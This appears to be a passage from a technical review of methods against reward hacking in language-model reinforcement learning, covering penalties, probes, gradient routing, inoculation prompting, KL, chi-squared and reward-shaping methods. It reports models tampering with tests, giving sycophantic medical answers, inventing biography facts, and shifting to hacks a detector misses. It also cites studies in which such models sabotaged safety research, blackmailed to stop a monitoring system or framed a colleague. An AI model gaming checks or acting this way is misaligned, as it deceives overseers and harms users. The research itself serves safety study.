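A penalty of half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking. Larger penalties did, but the harshest also damaged legitimate behaviour. It subtracted up to twice the correctness reward, in proportion to the detector's score, and in 40% of those runs the policy ended up giving almost only wrong answers.

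### Sycophancy in medical advice

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop paper by Wong and colleagues, also tested their methods on a hack that is harder to tell apart from good behaviour. It used a medical task with partial reward for sycophancy alongside the coding task. The best interventions across the two tasks performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

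Their later paper describes a medical task of this kind in detail. A patient asks a question and suggests an answer, such as whether a certain habit is harming their teeth. Half of the suggestions are right and half are wrong. A judging model compares the policy's reply with a real physician's and with the patient's suggestion, and the reward is:

- 1 if the reply agrees with the physician
- 0.5 if it disagrees with the physician but agrees with the patient
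- 0 otherwise

Wong and colleagues point out that sycophancy isn't the best strategy here, since a correct reply always earns a higher reward. It is still attractive for a weak model. If a policy agreed with every patient and the judge recognised each agreement, its average reward would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The untrained model answered only about 25% of the standard training questions correctly, so it would have to improve a great deal before honest answers earned a higher reward than that.

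The simple probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then made the probe flag more answers, replaced the penalty with screening, and used easier questions. Together, these changes reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level seen in training without the loophole.

| Version of the probe | Sycophantic answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
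|---|---|---|
| Simple | 18% | 10.4% |
| Improved | 75% | 48.1% |

The improved probe wrongly flagged almost half of the answers that weren't hacks, yet medical performance fell by only 1.2 points. The drop was probably small because the probe was used for screening, so each false flag only discarded an answer. A stronger judging model, also combined with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no measured drop in medical performance.

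These performance figures would not reveal the most likely side effect, a reluctance to agree with patients who are right. To isolate the model's medical ability, Wong and colleagues measured medical performance on questions without any suggestion from the patient. Earlier work on sycophancy found this kind of over-correction, and the task's correct suggestions could be used to check for it.

A third task shows side effects more clearly. The policy writes short biographies, and its reward combines detail, correctness and quality. Doubling the weight on detail leads it to invent facts. In the table, a detail score of 1 means at least 15 factual claims, and correctness is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

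| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Normal weight on detail | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight and improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

With the improved judge, the policy no longer filled its biographies with invented facts, and the biographies did not become vague. They contained slightly more claims than those of the policy trained with the normal weight, but a smaller share of the claims was correct. Suppressing the hack therefore did not fully restore what the policy would have learned from the better reward.

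### A trigger that cannot misfire

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a setting with no false flags. In the game of Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. The policy receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it returns both. It can hack by weakening the test or changing the problem.

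They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked examples from another model, of which about 1.2% contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate to 96%. The penalty, p, changed the reward as follows:

- 1 if the test passes and the solution is correct
- 1 − p if the test passes and the solution is wrong
- 0 if the test fails

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties of p = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A caught hack therefore still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, more than an honest failure. Since the detector never errs, honest work earns more on average than hacking once its success rate exceeds 1 − p, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest.

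Even so, every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. By the formula, the policy still gains from hacking on problems it cannot solve, which may be why some hacking remained. The true reward, the share of problems solved correctly, recovered and kept improving during training.

Prompts that forbade tampering suppressed hacking faster but did more harm. The true reward settled near 40% with the milder wording and fell to zero with the stricter one. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 78%.

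The penalty's effect carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the policy some visible tests and looked for solutions written only to pass them. As the penalty grew, such solutions fell from 38% to 15% of those that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

These shares come from a separate judging model, which Khalifa and colleagues checked against human labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across eight models and both sets of problems. The eight were the original, fine-tuned and ordinary reinforcement-learned models, so the check doesn't establish how well the judge works on penalised policies. For the ordinary reinforcement-learned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the judge disagreed with the human labels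 on 10% of LeetCode solutions, which is nearly as large as the 11-point drop there, so the larger drop on HumanEval is more convincing.

The penalty applies only when the solution is wrong, so an honest success can never lose reward, and the recovery of true reward therefore doesn't test what happens when a penalty hits honest work. Khalifa and colleagues say that a developer could get the same result without knowing the right answer, by comparing the returned files with the originals and penalising any tampering. But the policy has to write out both files in full, so a correct solution with a harmless change to the test file, such as a missing comment, would be penalised unless the comparison ignored such changes.

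### When the detector recognises only one kind of hack

Penalties can also displace hacking into forms the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in the same environment with a penalty triggered by a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of hack. The penalty eliminated that kind completely, but the policy then hacked in another way on about 26% of rollouts. The outcome was similar for every penalty size they tried, as one would expect, since the other hacks never triggered the penalty. Because the detector no longer flagged anything, a developer who relied on it could conclude that the policy had stopped hacking.

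Ward and colleagues propose a method that uses the detector without changing the reward. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only one, which the developers remove after training. They hope the removable set will absorb hacking in general, including the kinds the detector misses. The set they keep also learns from separate programming problems that the policy cannot hack.

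In eight runs, removing the first set reduced all kinds of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the task without a loophole, the resulting policies had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When Ward and colleagues let every rollout update both sets, about 22% of rollouts still hacked after the removal, so separating the flagged rollouts made a difference.

A false flag should do less harm here than under a penalty, because the policy still receives the full reward for a good rollout. But some of what it learns from that rollout goes into parameters that the developer later deletes, a loss that would resemble the one from screening. The size of this loss is unknown because the detector in this experiment missed hacks but did not flag honest work.

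### How inoculation prompting compares

Inoculation prompting asks the model to hack during training only, so it doesn't need a detector. In *Steering RL Training*, some policies trained this way rarely hacked afterwards, while others had learned the behaviour almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced coding performance most.

Khalifa and colleagues had more success with inoculation. Their policy hacked almost every time when the prompt described the loophole and almost never when it didn't. However, it solved few problems early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties preserved more of its problem-solving skill. In Ward and colleagues' version of the game, where the detector missed two kinds of hack, inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

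These results suggest that a penalty is the better choice when the detector is accurate and covers the hacks that occur. Inoculation becomes more attractive when the detector is inaccurate or misses some of those hacks, but a policy that spends its training on hacks gets less practice at honest work, and the wording of the prompt has a large effect on the outcome.

### Does penalising hacks prevent wider misalignment?

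MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models that learned to hack programming tasks in training also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in other settings. According to *Steering RL Training*, they also found that penalties with a perfect detector effectively limited this wider misbehaviour.

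*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the spread in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed and hacks passed. It then measured misalignment with automated conversations and two office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for its own benefit.

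Misalignment rose as the policies learned to hack, but not in policies that never learned to hack or were trained with the loopholes closed. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment low even though those policies did learn to hack. The prompt described hacking as acceptable in that setting, which seems to have stopped the model from associating hacking with a generally bad character.

The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, by training a model on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than models without that training.

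Unlike inoculation, a penalty is meant to stop the policy from learning to hack at all. If it succeeds, the results for policies that never hacked suggest that misalignment shouldn't spread from hacking. But a penalty that removes only the hacks its detector recognises, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment, leaves a policy that still hacks and may generalise from hacking to other misaligned behaviour. *Steering RL Training* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues succeeded with a penalty, but their success depended on a perfect detector, so it doesn't show how well a penalty works with an imperfect one.

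## Does a penalty on departing from the original model do less harm?

A KL penalty can be applied without describing the shortcut. It lowers the reward of any output that training has made more likely than it was in the original model, so it discourages learning in general, rather than mainly affecting honest work that resembles a known hack. In a recent programming experiment, a KL penalty stopped hacking completely but also prevented most of the gain in accuracy. Several alternatives seem to keep more of what the policy learns, although much of the evidence for them comes from judge models.

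### What the KL penalty discourages

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, give the standard form. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π₀(y|x) for the probability that the original model gave it:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The penalty subtracts β · ln 10, or about 2.3β, from the reward for an output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the original model, and it adds reward for an output that has become less likely. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, averaged over the policy's own outputs. It is zero only if the two models give every output the same probability.

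If training continued until no change could raise the average of R′, the policy would be:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one output has an original probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(1/β) is about 7.4, and the output's probability rises to about 7%. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 148, and the probability rises to about 60%.

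Training stops there because every output then has the same penalised reward. At 60%, the output is 60 times as likely as before, so the penalty takes 0.2 · ln 60, or 0.82, from its reward and leaves 0.18. The other outputs have become less likely, so each gains 0.18.

The formula contains only the original probability and the reward, so the output that started at 1% ends at 60% whether it is a hack or a brilliant solution that the original model rarely found. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the more general point that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

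The penalty does favour common outputs over rare ones. When a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the original model solved about 20% of problems and hacked in 0.09% of its answers. If both earned a reward of 1 and β were 0.2, training on a problem with these probabilities would produce 97% correct solutions and 0.4% hacks. On a problem that the model never solves, a hack with the same original probability would rise to 12% of answers.

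The penalty would suppress a correct solution as much as the hack if the original model produced both equally rarely. It therefore does the most harm to legitimate behaviour on hard problems, where correct solutions are already rare.

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

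### No hacking, but little learning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the penalty in the same programming task, where the model can replace the function that grades its program. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates, repeated each run three times, and tested the trained models on 150 new problems.

During training, the system prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. Zhao and colleagues tested the model with that prompt, with no system prompt, with a generic helpful-assistant prompt, and with a prompt prohibiting reward hacking. The accuracy column averages the results across these four conditions.

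| Training | Average accuracy | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 49.8% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The policy stopped hacking mainly because training barely changed it. Inoculation prompting did worse on both measures, with hacking rates of 23–45% and no gain in average accuracy.

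The penalty probably stopped the hacking by slowing the policy's changes, so that it rarely sampled the hack and training had little to reinforce. The formula for the optimum doesn't explain the result. The penalty's weight was 0.05, and a successful hack earned 3 points more than a failure that compiled. Since exp(3/0.05) is about 10^26, hacks would eventually take over on any problem the policy couldn't solve. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the 3 but not this conclusion. The policy might therefore still learn to hack in a longer run.

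Zhao and colleagues' alternative, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), measures the KL divergence under a different prompt from the one used for the task. They hypothesise that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no system prompt, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. PPR therefore rewards the policy for solving problems with the programmer prompt, but keeps its answers without a system prompt close to the original model's:

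objective = average reward with the programmer prompt − w · KL divergence without a system prompt

The policy is freer to change where it is learning the task, but PPR also suppressed hacking under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR made hacks rarer in every context, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to discover and reinforce them.

This explanation fits their results from fine-tuning models on worked examples of hacking, where the models didn't have to discover the hacks themselves. A similar penalty then left Qwen3-4B hacking in 74% of its answers under the training prompt, but reduced the average under other prompts from 70% to 11%. PPR can mostly confine a demonstrated behaviour to the training prompt, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

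PPR held back hacking but not accuracy, even though it also doesn't depend on which answers are correct. One likely reason is that correct programs were already common. If outputs are sorted into two kinds, raising one kind from 40% to 45% needs a KL divergence of only about 0.005, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% needs at least about 2.8. A light penalty can therefore strongly oppose a new exploit while hardly affecting a modest improvement in an existing skill.

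Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts at every PPR weight from 0.01 to 1, and raising the weight mainly reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report results for the ordinary KL penalty only at a weight of 0.05, so a smaller weight might have preserved more accuracy there too.

The difference in accuracy between the two penalties is also less certain than the drop in hacking. The difference averages about 4 points, while the accuracy of ordinary GRPO varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points, depending on the prompt.

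### When the true reward must have risen

An older approach measures the distance from the original model differently. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r under the original policy. They define reward hacking as ending with a lower true reward than the original policy.

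They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the original policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies behave. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action by how often the original did, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1.

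The true reward must therefore have risen if the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the threshold is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If the policy has moved further and χ² is 4, the threshold is 1.2. A proxy gain of 0.9 then no longer guarantees an increase, and the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.38.

This is a stronger guarantee than a KL penalty offers, but r depends on the true reward, so a developer has to estimate r. The guarantee also covers only the average true reward, which can rise even if the policy loses a particular good behaviour.

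χ² punishes rare behaviour much more severely than KL does. Raising an output from 1% to 60% gives a KL divergence of about 2.1 and a χ² of about 35. If the output started at 0.01%, KL only rises to about 4.9, but χ² rises to about 3,600. This makes a bizarre exploit very expensive, and it does the same to an excellent answer that the original model almost never gave.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the original at each step can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in how often each glucose level occurs detects this, while a penalty on changes in each choice barely does. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

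Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments with these proxies:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. The hack was to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
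- In the chatbot test, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.
- In a simple grid game about watering tomatoes, the robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The χ² column compares situations and actions together, except for the chatbot, where it compares answers.

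| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

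Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, but in some cases they also prevented most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. The KL penalty left the policy about where it started in pandemic and glucose control. With the χ² penalty, the policy achieved 86% of that improvement in glucose control but only 11% in pandemic control.

Much of the advantage came from comparing situations as well as actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues applied KL to both together, it scored −48.9 on glucose control, nearly as well as χ². In the chatbot test, the penalties differed only in whether they used χ² or KL, and the 0.13 difference in their scores was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table also shows each penalty at the weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer usually can't measure.

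### Penalties on internal signals

A policy can write very different text from the original model without hacking, so some researchers penalise changes inside a network instead of changes in output probabilities. Miao and colleagues measured "energy loss" in the policy's final layer, which they define as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and most in answers that GPT-4 identified as hacks.

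Their penalty is proportional to how far the energy loss has moved from the original model's value on the same prompt:

R′ = R − η · |energy loss of the policy − energy loss of the original model|

They also prove that, up to a threshold, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much the answer can depend on the prompt. This is consistent with hacked answers ignoring the question, but a lower limit doesn't mean that a given answer is irrelevant. Above the threshold, a higher energy loss raises the limit instead, and the effect on relevance is an open question.

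*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same first author, bases its penalty on the reward model's internal activations. The reward model learns to compress each answer into a short vector that keeps only what predicts human preference. Hacked answers tended to lie far from the original model's answers in this compressed space. The penalty grows with an answer's Mahalanobis distance from the average of the original answers, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where those answers vary little.

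Both papers compare their penalty with a KL penalty by asking GPT-4 which answer is better. The table gives the share of wins and losses for the new penalty on two sets of test prompts; the remaining comparisons were ties. In the last three rows, both sides used the new reward model, so only the penalty differs.

| Penalty and model | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
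| Energy loss, Llama3-8B | 59%, 11% | 46%, 21% |
| Energy loss, Mistral-7B | 38%, 26% | 36%, 34% |
| Compressed space, Llama2-7B | 57%, 13% | 30%, 24% |
| Compressed space, Mistral-7B | 51%, 16% | 33%, 27% |
| Compressed space, Qwen2.5-7B | 51%, 17% | 32%, 28% |

The gains are clear on helpfulness and mostly small on harmlessness. The energy-loss experiments suggest why the KL penalty fell behind. It prevented the late decline in win rate that occurred under ordinary reinforcement learning, but the win rate also rose less. The new penalties allow more variation in wording, which probably matters more for a helpful explanation than for a safe reply to a harmful request.

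Neither signal is specific to hacking. A good answer unlike anything the original model wrote could also have an unusual energy loss or lie far from the average in the compressed space. The comparisons suggest that these methods penalize such good answers less often than KL does, but they measure overall quality and would not reveal whether the policy had stopped giving a small group of good answers.

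### Limiting what a hack can earn

The damage from a hack also depends on how much reward it can collect. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, put an upper limit on the reward and subtract nothing for suspicious behaviour. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r₀ of an answer from the original model:

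R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer. An answer that scores the same as the original earns 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher earns almost 1. The first 2 points add 0.38 and the next 8 add only 0.12, so a policy gains little by raising an already high score.

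Limiting the reward for high scores suits reward models whose highest scores are the least trustworthy. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference stopped matching an outside judge's verdicts once it passed about 0.8. One of their policies, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. But the limit also applies when the quality is real, so an outstanding answer earns little more than a good one.

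In their first experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The policy won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the original model after training on the unlimited reward, and 70.8% after training with PAR. Both runs used a very light KL penalty (weight 0.005). In separate runs, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues didn't include the heavier penalty in this benchmark, so the 70-point difference doesn't show that PAR is better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

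PAR mainly keeps performance from declining as training continues. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little for the best checkpoint of a run, so a developer who stops training at the right moment would gain less from it. They attribute much of its benefit to a more stable critic, because critics have trouble learning from very large rewards.

PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unlimited reward fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the PAR run ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR ended slightly behind the unlimited reward, at about 81% compared with 84%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also weaken the limit, because it magnifies the small differences between high scores that PAR had compressed.
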